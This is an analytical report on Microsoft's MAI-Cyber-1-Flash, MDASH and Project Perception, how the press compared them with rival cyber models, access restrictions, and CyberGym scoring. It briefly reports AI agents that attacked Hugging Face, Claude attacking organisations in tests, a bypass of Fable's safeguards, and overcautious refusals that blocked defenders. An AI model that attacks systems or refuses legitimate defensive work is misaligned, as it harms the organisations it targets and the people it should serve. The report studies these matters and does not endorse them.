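According to its model card, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is available only in private preview on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, and only for use inside MDASH. Microsoft reviews and approves each customer. It treats any use other than defensive security work in MDASH as out of scope, so a customer can't connect the model to its own log-analysis tool. The public preview that opened on 3 August was for Project Perception and did not change these terms.

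The restriction has a safety benefit. Someone who misused an MDASH account would get a system for scanning and patching code, rather than the model that comes with a Red account, which answers almost any request for an attack. MDASH could still be dangerous, because a criminal could use it to scan a widely used open-source program without reporting the flaws it found.

Microsoft also made the model itself restrictive. Its safeguards may activate when a request is ambiguous or "resembles potentially harmful activity", and Microsoft accepts that this will sometimes happen "even when the user may have a legitimate defensive goal". Microsoft may relax the safeguards as it learns how customers use the model. The model card contrasts this approach with "broadly permissive" cyber models. It doesn't name any, but the description fits OpenAI's specialised models. The card gives no refusal rate to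 compare with OpenAI's 95% and 2%.

### Would Microsoft's system have helped Hugging Face?

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash almost certainly could not have helped Hugging Face during the attack. It came out two weeks after the company had shut the agents out. Even if it had been ready, Hugging Face would have needed approval as an MDASH customer beforehand. MDASH would then have searched the company's source code for flaws, while the urgent job was to work out what the agents had done.

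Even if the security team had found a way to submit the log, the safeguards might well have blocked it, because a record of an attack closely resembles harmful activity. It is also unclear how well the model could have analyzed the log. It scored 0.33 on a malware analysis benchmark, the closest of its published tests to this work, but this is weak evidence because Microsoft tested the model alone and gives no rival's score. Microsoft also hosts the model, so the log and the credentials would have left Hugging Face's systems.

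OpenAI's programme, as it stood in July, would have been more useful because it covered malware analysis and reduced the kind of automatic blocking that Hugging Face ran into. But Hugging Face would have had to join before the attack, and it would unknowingly have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

Microsoft's MDASH system could have helped more before July. It looks for places where outside data enters a program, so a scan might have found one or both flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing in time for the company to fix them. Nobody has reported testing this, and MDASH misses some flaws.

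Project Perception comes closer to what Hugging Face needed during the incident, because some of its agents investigate attacks. But the agents rely on data from Microsoft's security products, so a company that doesn't already use those products would have a lot to set up first.

### Anthropic's restrictions

In April, Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to a few companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, while OpenAI was opening its own security programme to thousands of people, as Neowin noted in May. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

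Willison notes that Anthropic's Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. That makes Fable safer to offer widely. But if Fable was one of the models that refused Hugging Face's requests, it also refused to help defenders who only wanted to understand an attack.

According to Forlini, the US government further restricted Anthropic's models in June by using export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. Defenders who rely on a single hosted model can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

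### The arguments for and against restriction

A model that explained attack code to anyone who claimed to be a victim would also help attackers fix their exploits. An attacker could paste in an exploit that failed, claim to have found it in a log, and ask what it was meant to do and why it didn't work. A provider that checks who its users are beforehand doesn't have to judge whether such a story is true.

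The strongest models also find flaws faster than people can repair them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of one popular operating system, any of which could help an attacker gain greater control of a machine. A restricted release gives developers time to start patching such flaws before criminals can use the same model to look for them.

Critics reply that the restrictions mostly constrain defenders. Delangue pointed out that attackers "don't respect any guardrails", and Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig had documented a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier in July. Randolph Barr, security chief of Cequence Security, made a similar point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* and found it ironic that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access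 to models harms security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also getting high refusal rates from leading models.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, went further, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway.

Sacks is largely right about reading attack logs. GLM-5.2 could already read them, so the American safeguards kept very little from criminals and slowed a defender down. The argument is much weaker for writing exploits. GLM-5.1, the previous version, scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. GLM-5.2 may well be better, and later open models will probably be better still, so restriction can only delay the spread of this ability. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities.

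There is some evidence that people who will never get access to the models still benefit from them when they install repaired software. OpenAI reports on its programme page, *Daybreak*, that a project with the security firm Trail of Bits covering 65 open-source programs has produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. However, there are far more findings than accepted fixes, even allowing for duplicates and false alarms, so defenders lose part of their head start.

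This indirect protection doesn't extend to a company's private code, because repairs to open-source programs won't remove flaws there. For those flaws, the company needs a capable model or a security firm that has one.

Restricting tools that write exploits is therefore much easier to justify than restricting help with an investigation. OpenAI's two tiers roughly follow this division, since Blue covers incident response and Red covers exploit development. Microsoft's rules don't, because they exclude both a victim's log analysis and an attacker's request for malware. OpenAI could help more in emergencies by approving incident-response teams in advance for its newer models too, without giving them the specialised ones. A company that had never applied would still need an approved partner or a model of its own.

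## Which other cyber-defence models did the press compare with Microsoft's?

Reporters mostly compared Microsoft's launch with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Some also mentioned Cisco, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. These companies offered different kinds of products, and several reports compared a whole system with a single model without pointing out the difference.

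The press began making these comparisons before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, *Así es Project Perception, la inteligencia artificial de Microsoft* (Miranda, 2026) presented Project Perception as a rival to Claude Mythos that would find flaws in Windows. That description fits MDASH better than the platform Microsoft announced ten days later, whose agents also investigate alerts and coordinate repairs across a company's machines.

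### The rival products

Google's products were the closest match. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026) cited it as one reason Microsoft was "not first out of the gate". Google Cloud also rolled out CodeMender a few days before Microsoft's event, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception*. Google DeepMind had introduced CodeMender in October 2025 as an agent that finds and patches flaws in code. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber can run inside CodeMender, much as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash runs inside MDASH.

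Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* likens Microsoft's Project Perception platform to Google's AI Threat Defense. Google's product, released in May, uses red, blue and green agents from Wiz, its cloud security company. For a customer choosing a security platform, this comparison is more useful than any with Mythos, but few other reports made it.

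OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specialised version of GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, although Infosecurity Magazine had called it a "cybersecurity model" in an earlier headline. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to MDASH was Daybreak, which combined its models with the coding tool Codex. Neowin's *Microsoft unveils MDASH, a multi-model agentic AI system that beats Anthropic's Mythos* lists Daybreak's jobs in May as code review, threat modelling, checking patches and advice on fixes.

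Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April with Project Glasswing. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Tests Mythos to Identify and Mitigate Vulnerabilities* describes the model as positioned specifically for defensive security. Anthropic did first release it for that purpose, but presented it as a general-purpose model that happened to be very good at security work. Neowin groups Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning system, with Project Glasswing and says that both focus on scanning code, validating the findings and suggesting patches for a person to review.

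SecurityWeek and CNBC wrote that Microsoft had beaten Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE wrote only "Mythos" and dated it to the April preview, so its readers could easily have thought Microsoft had beaten the older version.

SiliconANGLE also mentioned Cisco's Antares, a family of small open-weight models for locating vulnerabilities in code. Constellation Research mentioned AWS only in passing, without naming a product. Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that shares tools for making open-weight models more secure. Microsoft joined it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google did not.

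| Developer | Product | Date in 2026 | Type | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 27 July | Specialised model | Finding, checking and patching flaws inside MDASH |
| Microsoft | MDASH | 12 May | Whole system | Finding, proving and patching flaws |
| Microsoft | Project Perception | 27 July | Whole system | Running security operations, including repairs |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Specialised model | Finding flaws |
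| Google | CodeMender | July (Google Cloud) | Whole system | Finding and patching flaws |
| Google | AI Threat Defense | May | Whole system | Running security operations |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Specialised model | Finding flaws and proving them with exploits |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June (preview) | General model | General work, including security |
| OpenAI | Daybreak | By mid-May | Programme combining models and tools | Reviewing code and checking patches |
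| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | By June | General model | General work, with strong security abilities |
| Anthropic | Claude Security | By mid-May | Whole system | Finding flaws and suggesting patches |
| Cisco | Antares | 21 July | Specialised models | Finding flaws |
| Nvidia | Open Secure AI Alliance | July | Industry alliance | Sharing tools to secure open-weight models |

### Comparing a system with a model

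Kovacs's SecurityWeek article, *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model*, treats the launch mainly as a ranking of products. According to the line under the headline, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash topped Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. Four paragraphs into the article, Kovacs explains that it did so in combination with MDASH and GPT-5.4. Someone who read only the top of the article would think that a small Microsoft model had beaten the leading models by itself.

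Crediting MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone with the 95.95% score would be a serious mistake, because Microsoft's entry also included GPT-5.4. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Mustafa Suleyman said at the launch that GPT-5.4 was about ten times the size of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The Hacker News' headline, *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%*, accurately credits the score to the system and presents the model as one of its parts. Quartz named GPT-5.4 in its opening lines, as did CNBC's *Microsoft touts cost-saving AI model for cybersecurity*.

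A harness can greatly improve results even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks on its first attempt. If the harness can recognise the failures and lets the model try those tasks again, and it solves 80% of them, the total rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96, or 96%. Real gains would be smaller, since the tasks a model fails on its first attempt are usually the harder ones. But a customer who saw only the two scores might conclude that the higher-scoring product contained a better model.

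Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well as Mythos. However, its user had to provide more "scaffolding", meaning much of the structure that a harness like MDASH provides automatically.

The comparison with Google's entry was the closest to like for like in Microsoft's launch chart because it was between two systems. A caption in CircleID's *Microsoft Launches AI Cybersecurity Model to Boost MDASH Performance and Cut Costs* lists that entry as Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in CodeMender. Kovacs and Infosecurity Magazine named only Google's model.

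Comparing a specialised model with a general one can be reasonable when deciding which to buy for security work. It is weaker evidence of whether specialised training helps, partly because companies specialise their models for different reasons. Microsoft trained MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to do MDASH's tasks cheaply, while OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less. Schneier also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 is a general model, so a product with "Cyber" in its name won't necessarily find more flaws.

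The outlets didn't agree on how Microsoft's products fitted together either. Kovacs wrote that Microsoft was offering the model through Project Perception, and Constellation Research described Perception as providing agents for work in MDASH. Suleyman and Gallot instead say that MDASH scans code and feeds its findings into Perception. A company that only wanted to scan its own software could have concluded from Kovacs's or Constellation's report that it would be buying a complete security platform.

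### A race between companies

Axios presented the launch as part of a race to help defenders keep up with attackers who use AI. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils Project Perception and New AI Cyber Model for Enterprise Security* also described an escalating race among AI companies to build defences before criminals gain a lasting advantage. This race explains why so many companies announced similar products within a few weeks.

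As an example of the threat, Cybersecurity Dive cited a May report by Google's threat intelligence team that hackers had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit for a mass attack. Researchers warned the software's developer in time to prevent it. CyberScoop's *Microsoft debuts AI cybersecurity offerings as competition heats up* was more sceptical, noting that the direst warnings about AI attacks had not come true. The two accounts are compatible, since hackers had shown they could use AI to prepare a serious attack, but that attack was prevented.

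The race framing makes it easy to confuse competition between security companies with the contest between defenders and attackers. Microsoft could outsell Google without making anyone safer, for instance if MDASH found flaws faster than its customers could install the patches. Defenders could also benefit from several competing products.

Comparing the models also makes the companies look more separate than they are. Microsoft was a member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and was testing Mythos in the spring. Microsoft's MDASH system can also run rivals' models, so a customer could buy it and use it with one that Microsoft claimed to have beaten. Taesoo Kim has named GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus among the choices, according to IT Brew's *From early cloud to new AI, Microsoft’s Hayete Gallot has handled hype*.

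### Price

CNBC, CyberScoop and ITPro gave more attention to cost. Across the coverage, reporters described the 50% saving in two incompatible ways.

Quartz, Kovacs, SiliconANGLE and TechRadar compared the new system's cost with earlier versions of MDASH. But CyberScoop wrote that it could do the job at half the cost of other leading models, and Infosecurity Magazine reported Suleyman's claim that it cost about half as much as competing systems. Microsoft caused much of this confusion, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, advertised "50% of the cost of leading models", a phrase ITPro put in its headline. Only the comparison with earlier versions of MDASH holds up, so a company that already used Google's or Anthropic's tools couldn't assume that switching would halve its bill.

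The business background also helps explain the emphasis on cost. *AI攻防时代来临！微软推出旗下首款网络安全专用AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), reports that Microsoft's shares had fallen 19% since the start of the year. It quotes UBS analysts, who wrote the day before the launch that investors had come to see Microsoft's heavy reliance on OpenAI as a risk. A cheaper model that took over most of MDASH's work therefore addressed two of the investors' worries.

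Millward reported in *CRN*, a magazine for companies that resell technology, that Scott Woodgate of Microsoft said the agents could increase the profit margins of firms that run security for others. If so, those firms might keep some of the saving instead of passing it on to their customers.

### Several models, or dependence on one supplier

Constellation Research concluded from the July announcements that "cybersecurity needs to be multimodel". Nadella made a similar argument, saying the cost was lower because the harness was not tied to any one family of models.

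The other companies' announcements give Constellation Research's conclusion little support. Google put its own model in its own harness, Cisco released small models for one task, and Nvidia's alliance is about securing open-weight models. MDASH's results also don't show by themselves that a mixture of models finds more flaws than one strong model would. Microsoft would need to run the same harness with only GPT-5.4 and compare the results, and Constellation Research cites no such test.

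The Decoder correctly stressed that Microsoft still needed OpenAI for the hardest tasks, and Constellation Research was also right that Microsoft was reducing its dependence on expensive leading models. The Decoder added that Microsoft had become an advocate of open-weight models after years of growing its cloud business through exclusive distribution of OpenAI's models.

The analyst firm Forrester pointed out that Project Perception doesn't rely only on Microsoft's model either, because its harness can choose among several. Forrester saw the new model as a sign that Microsoft wanted to control the entire set of security products, manage its costs and tune models for specific tasks. The Decoder made Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI clear, but not how easily Microsoft could switch suppliers.

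### Safety

TechRadar was unusual in focusing mainly on safety. CyberScoop mentioned the Hugging Face attack alongside Microsoft's statement that an unnamed third party had assessed the model, but didn't examine how the companies' precautions differed. Most other reports mentioned the attack only as background or not at all.

Hayete Gallot, Microsoft's head of security, used the attack as a selling point. Cailian Press quotes her as arguing that it proved the need for AI defences against malicious attackers with AI tools. Hugging Face did use AI to analyse the attack, but the AI was a general open-weight model, and no malicious person had directed the agents. The incident is therefore weak evidence for buying a specialised security product, and also a reason to ask how the seller tests its own models.

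TechRadar asked that question only about Microsoft and OpenAI. A customer choosing among all the products in the July coverage would need the same information about Google, Anthropic and Cisco. The two-company comparison was too narrow because it left out Anthropic, which later disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests.

### Microsoft's figures and outside comment

Coverage of the launch relied heavily on Microsoft. Of ten reports, nine repeated the company's claim to have beaten its rivals on CyberGym, and none of these cited an independent test of the new system. The nine came from Axios, Cailian Press, Constellation Research, CyberScoop, The Decoder, Infosecurity Magazine, SecurityWeek, SiliconANGLE and TechRadar. The tenth, from Cybersecurity Dive, did not mention the benchmark.

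Some outlets were more careful than others about where the results came from. TechRadar warned that the performance figures were "so far, Microsoft's own". Constellation Research stated as a fact that the model outperformed Mythos when used in MDASH. Infosecurity Magazine attributed Microsoft's score to "the CyberGym benchmark", which could have led readers to think that the researchers who run CyberGym had confirmed it. Those researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, do publish a ranking of agents, and IT Brew reported before the launch that MDASH was second, behind an entry listed as Claude Opus 4.6.

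CyberScoop and Axios made small errors when they shortened the results, and both errors made Microsoft's lead look bigger. CyberScoop wrote that Microsoft was 12 percentage points ahead of the next-best competitor. That was roughly its lead over Mythos, but Infosecurity Magazine's fuller list puts GPT-5.5-Cyber second, about 10 points behind Microsoft. Axios gave GPT-5.5-Cyber a score of around 83%, although the list has it at 85.6%.

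Only two of the ten reports quoted anyone outside Microsoft about the company's position. Cailian Press quoted the UBS analysts, who had written about investors before the launch. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Allie Mellen, a principal analyst at Forrester, who said that building the model on Microsoft's own data "ensures" that it is best suited to that data and to Microsoft's products. Constellation Research is an analyst firm, so its own article was also outside comment, though it didn't test anything.

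Mellen's argument is plausible, but "ensures" is too strong. Suleyman told an interviewer that Microsoft had used less than 1% of its security data to train the model, according to Cailian Press. The unused data might make later models much better, or it might add little if Microsoft had already chosen the most useful part. Either way, the huge amount of data Microsoft holds is weak evidence of how good this model is.

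Reporters had little chance to check the claims themselves. SiliconANGLE published its article on the day of the launch, a week before the preview opened, and the model was available only to customers Microsoft had approved. But reporters could have asked Google, OpenAI or Anthropic whether the chart represented their products fairly, and none of the ten reports includes a response from any of the three.

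More detailed outside comment came in August, after the preview had begun. The United Nations University wrote that "organizations buy outcomes, not benchmark scores" and warned that a good CyberGym result doesn't necessarily show that a system can avoid false alarms or safely repair machines in use.

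## Does the 96% score show that Microsoft's system beats its rivals?

The score doesn't show that Microsoft's system beats its rivals by the margin Microsoft advertised. The 96% counts a task as solved if the system crashes the program in any way, even if it misses the flaw the task is about. On 13 August, Microsoft published two stricter scores, 90.4% and 86.3%. By the strictest count, its lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber, the best of the four rivals in its launch chart, may be less than one percentage point.

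### What a CyberGym task involves

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the benchmark in June 2025. *CyberGym* (2025) describes 1,507 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability in one of 188 software projects. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. Developers have since fixed these vulnerabilities, so the Berkeley team has a copy of each program from before the fix and another from after it.

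In one task, the flaw is in a component called dnie, which doesn't properly check the length of the data it decompresses, so the data can overflow the memory set aside for it. The AI system gets a description of this flaw and the unrepaired source code, which in some projects runs to millions of lines. It has to write an input, such as a malformed file, that triggers the flaw, and it can test and revise its attempts. Wang, Shi and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website, *CyberGym*, that an input succeeds only if it triggers the flaw in the unrepaired version and not in the repaired one.

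If an input crashes both copies, the system has usually hit some other flaw. These accidental finds can be useful. Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed repaired programs and traced some of them to 17 incomplete repairs. Thirty-five of the 759 also crashed the latest versions of their programs, which led the team to 10 previously unknown flaws.

Companies mostly report results from CyberGym's Level 1, which gives a system a description of a flaw that someone has already found and tests whether the system can locate and prove it. That is easier than the job a customer usually faces, because a company that scans its own code wants to find flaws nobody has described yet. Suleyman and Gallot nonetheless call CyberGym "the gold standard" for testing whether systems can find real vulnerabilities.

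Wang and colleagues say that CyberGym performance correlates strongly with the ability to discover new flaws. They ran two models on the latest code of 431 projects without giving them any descriptions of flaws. GPT-5 found 22 confirmed, previously unknown flaws, and GPT-4.1 found 7. This supports using the benchmark to tell a strong model from a weaker one, but it gives much less support to the idea that a few points near the top of the ranking make any difference to a customer.

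### Microsoft's three scores

In the original announcement of 27 July, Suleyman and Gallot gave MDASH's score as 96%, "+12 pt above Mythos", without stating a scoring rule. In the version updated on 13 August, they labelled the 96% an any-crash score, added the two stricter scores and explained all three. They also dropped the 12-point figure and now claim only that MDASH outperforms Mythos on the CyberGym leaderboard.

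| Rule | What counts as success | Microsoft's score | Tasks solved, out of 1,507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input crashes the program through any flaw | 95.95% | About 1,446 |
| Any of several | At least one of the system's inputs triggers the known flaw | 90.4% | About 1,362 |
| Final submission | The one input that the system chooses triggers the known flaw | 86.3% | About 1,301 |

Suppose MDASH writes two inputs for the dnie task. The first crashes an unrelated part of the program, and the second triggers the dnie flaw. MDASH succeeds under the any-crash and any-of rules, but it succeeds under the final-submission rule only if it chooses the second input as its answer. If it had written only the first input, the task would count only towards the 96%.

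MDASH therefore crashed the program without triggering the right flaw in about 84 tasks. In about 61 more, it apparently wrote a correct input but submitted a different one. Some of those 61 may instead be crashes that Microsoft excluded, because it says it filtered out cases that CyberGym's automatic checker might wrongly accept.

Choosing the right input is hard because the system isn't supposed to see the repaired copy. It has to judge from the description and the crash whether it has hit the right flaw. The Chinese company Tencent (2026) first scored 85.1%, but its agent had received feedback from the repaired copy in part of that run. After Tencent talked to the CyberGym team and removed the feedback, its score fell to 84.0%, or 1,265 of 1,506 tasks.

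In May, the leaderboard's rules required an input that triggered the known flaw, so an unrelated crash didn't count. A team could make several attempts at each task, and one success was enough. The final-submission rule, which the organisers introduced in July, is stricter still. There is a case for counting any crash, because a company scanning its own software would want to hear about every flaw, and an unrelated crash might turn out to be a zero-day. Microsoft's 96% is a real result, but it doesn't measure what the leaderboard uses to rank systems.

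### Which rule produced the rivals' scores?

CBINEWS lists all the rival scores from Microsoft's launch. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, running in CodeMender, 83.2%. Microsoft's announcement doesn't state the rule behind any of these scores.

The best clue comes from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which scored 83.1% in April. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' guide to the benchmark, Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks and reported the result as pass@1, meaning the model had one attempt at each task. Tech Jacks also says a task passes only if the input crashes the old copy but not the repaired one, so Anthropic probably didn't count unrelated crashes.

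Even so, pass@1 doesn't exactly match either of Microsoft's stricter scores. A model can write several inputs during one attempt, and Anthropic may have accepted any correct one or only the last. Anthropic may also have scored Mythos 5 differently from the preview.

The rules for the other three scores are even less clear. OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5-Cyber probably predates the July rule, since Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre behind CyberGym, had highlighted the model's progress by 24 June.

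Nobody has published all five results under the same rule, so readers can only calculate Microsoft's lead for each of its three scores.

| Rival | Rival's score | Lead if rivals also counted any crash | Lead if they used the any-of rule | Lead if they used the final-submission rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 10.4 points | 4.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 12.2 points | 6.6 points | 2.5 points |
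| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 12.4 points | 6.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in CodeMender | 83.2% | 12.8 points | 7.2 points | 3.1 points |

The 12-point lead over Mythos is unproven. It is correct only if Anthropic counted any crash, as Microsoft did, and Tech Jacks Solutions' reporting on the preview suggests it didn't. If Anthropic required the known flaw, the lead is between 2.5 and 6.6 points. Microsoft's score changes by almost 10 points between the loosest rule and the strictest, so a difference in rules could account for about four fifths of the advertised lead.

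A difference of 12.2 points is about 183 tasks, and a difference of 2.5 points is about 38. The smallest lead in the table, 0.7 points over GPT-5.5-Cyber, is about 11 tasks.

Some of the smaller leads could also be luck. If two equally good systems each solve about 86% of 1,507 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,507), or about 1.3 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 2.5 points. The range is probably a little narrower, because the systems attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Still, a 0.7-point lead is effectively a tie, and Tencent's score fell by more than that when it corrected one breach of the rules. The 2.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is borderline.

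Time limits, the number of attempts and internet access can also affect the results. NSFOCUS, a security company that also entered the benchmark, allows its system up to four and a half hours per task and counts one attempt. Microsoft's announcement gives neither a time limit nor the number of attempts. Internet access matters because the flaws are old and information about many of them is public. Tencent threw out and reran 127 attempts in which its agent had looked things up outside the test environment.

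The model 12 points behind Microsoft's system was almost certainly Mythos 5, since 95.95 minus 83.8 is 12.15. The gap to Mythos Preview is 12.85, which Microsoft would presumably have rounded up to 13. Press reports were inconsistent, with The Decoder and Quartz (2026) naming Mythos without a version and the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift naming Fable 5, which isn't among the four rivals that CBINEWS lists. Kovacs also named GPT-5.6 Sol, and Microsoft's any-crash score was about 12 points above that model too.

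### The leaderboard after July

Microsoft's MDASH was third in the public ranking in mid-August, behind two Chinese systems, according to 江 (2026), in *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*. Sangfor, a security company, led with 93.1%, and Whitzard, from Fudan University in Shanghai, had 91.2%. An entry from Wiz was fourth. *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), a post from the Fudan research centre CGAIG, adds that Whitzard also beat Claude Mythos.

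MDASH's third place is a little puzzling. On 5 August, IT之家's *国际 AI 安全榜单 CyberGym 今日放榜* (2026) had reported that DoGNAVY, a system developed partly by the Chinese security team DARKNAVY, was third with 90.8%. Both of Microsoft's scores for triggering the known flaw are lower than that, so MDASH should have ranked below DoGNAVY. The organisers may have removed or rescored an entry between the two reports.

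The top score then rose quickly. TrendAI (2026), the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, announced on 26 August that it had taken first place with 97%. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, had reached 98.5% by 11 September, according to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*. The latest leader, a system from the Chinese security company 360, scored 99.4%, as 中金在线's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026) reported on 30 October.

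The leader's 99.4% score leaves about nine tasks unsolved, compared with about 206 for MDASH's final-submission score. These counts are comparable only if the organisers scored both entries by the same rule, but MDASH is well below the leader even on Microsoft's any-crash score.

On 28 September, Alibaba also announced that it had taken first place, with only 88.9% (快科技's *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026)). Ant Group's score was already much higher by then, so the claim presumably refers to a ranking of single models. The name of Alibaba's model, XekRung-27B, suggests that it has 27 billion parameters. If its score used the July rule, one fairly small model did better than MDASH did with more than 100 agents and GPT-5.4.

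Several of these results show how much the software around a model contributes. The Fudan team used a single cheap model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and 江 reports that the team's score was 14.5% better than DeepSeek's with the same model. An earlier version of Whitzard scored only 68.9%. The model calls for the full benchmark cost the team less than 5,000 yuan (about $700).

TrendAI reports that nearly a third of its successful inputs involved no AI. On about a quarter of the tasks, fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs) did better than hours of AI reasoning. TrendAI used seven models from four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for the rest. TrendAI's 97% and MDASH's 96% are evidence of very good systems for this kind of task, but it would be odd to treat either score as a ranking of anyone's model.

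Scores have also risen so quickly that small leads are less informative. The best systems solved about 20% of the tasks when CyberGym came out and 99.4% sixteen months later. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security firm depthfirst argues that companies now tune their systems to a fixed, public set of tasks. It also found failures that had little to do with a system's ability, such as those caused by a description that didn't match the repair. It thinks the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect this tuning more than ability at real security work.

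depthfirst sells security products and plans to publish its own evaluation methods, so it has some interest in moving the industry on. The scores of 98.5% and 99.4% also suggest that few of the tasks are truly unsolvable. Its argument about tuning is harder to dismiss, because a fixed test is exactly where tuning would produce scores like these. depthfirst also wants benchmarks to count false alarms, which Level 1 doesn't do. A customer whose engineers have to check every alert would care about that at least as much as about the last few points of success.

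### What the small model achieved alone

The 95.95% belongs to MDASH running both MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4, as Axios reported, and Microsoft has published no CyberGym score for the small model alone. The Microsoft model card does give results on other benchmarks, where the model ran with a simple harness and no help from OpenAI:

| Benchmark | What it tests | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
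| CRSBench | Complete systems for automated security work | 0.651 |
| CyberSecEval 4, threat intelligence | Understanding information about attackers | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval 4, malware analysis | Understanding malicious software | 0.33 |
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| ExploitGym | Turning known flaws into working exploits | 0 in all three categories |

The model did best on CRSBench, the benchmark closest to its job in MDASH, and worst on the two benchmarks that require exploits. This pattern fits a model that Microsoft trained for defensive work, though some of the low scores may reflect refusals. The model card doesn't include any rival's scores on these tests, so we can't tell from them whether the model is better or worse than its competitors.

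Microsoft credits the small model with a large improvement in MDASH. According to the model card, MDASH's CyberGym score rose from 88.4% to 95.95% when MAI-Cyber-1-Flash replaced 80% of the system's existing models. The card doesn't include the scoring rule for either result. Microsoft has since said that the 95.95% counts any crash. If the 88.4% required triggering the known flaw, it should be compared with 90.4%, the newer score under that rule, and the improvement is only two percentage points.

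MDASH had already scored about 96.5% in June without the new model, based on its 52 failures. If Microsoft counted successes the same way in June and July, the small model slightly lowered MDASH's best score while cutting its cost, which is still useful. That result fits the more modest wording on Microsoft's product page, which doesn't claim a lead.

### MAI Cyber 2 Flash and a harder benchmark

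When Microsoft announced MAI Cyber 2 Flash on 17 November, it reported results on a newer benchmark from largely the same Berkeley group. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of discovering a flaw, writing an input that triggers it, and repairing the code, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The test is much closer to what MDASH does for customers, although depthfirst notes that it still covers a limited range of programming languages and types of flaw.

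Microsoft's new model scored 92.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% at half its reasoning budget. A reasoning budget limits how much a model can work through a problem before it answers. According to TrustList, Microsoft's model cost less than 2% as much per task in this evaluation.

Microsoft started from 905 tasks, slightly fewer than the 920 that Shi and colleagues describe, and sensibly excluded 92 of them, about one in ten, because they overlapped with the model's training data. A model that has already seen a flaw and its repair can remember the answer, which would make it look better at finding flaws than it is. The July model card mentions no similar exclusion for CyberGym, whose flaws are also old and public. Microsoft can't easily check what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's model may have had an advantage on some of the remaining 813 tasks.

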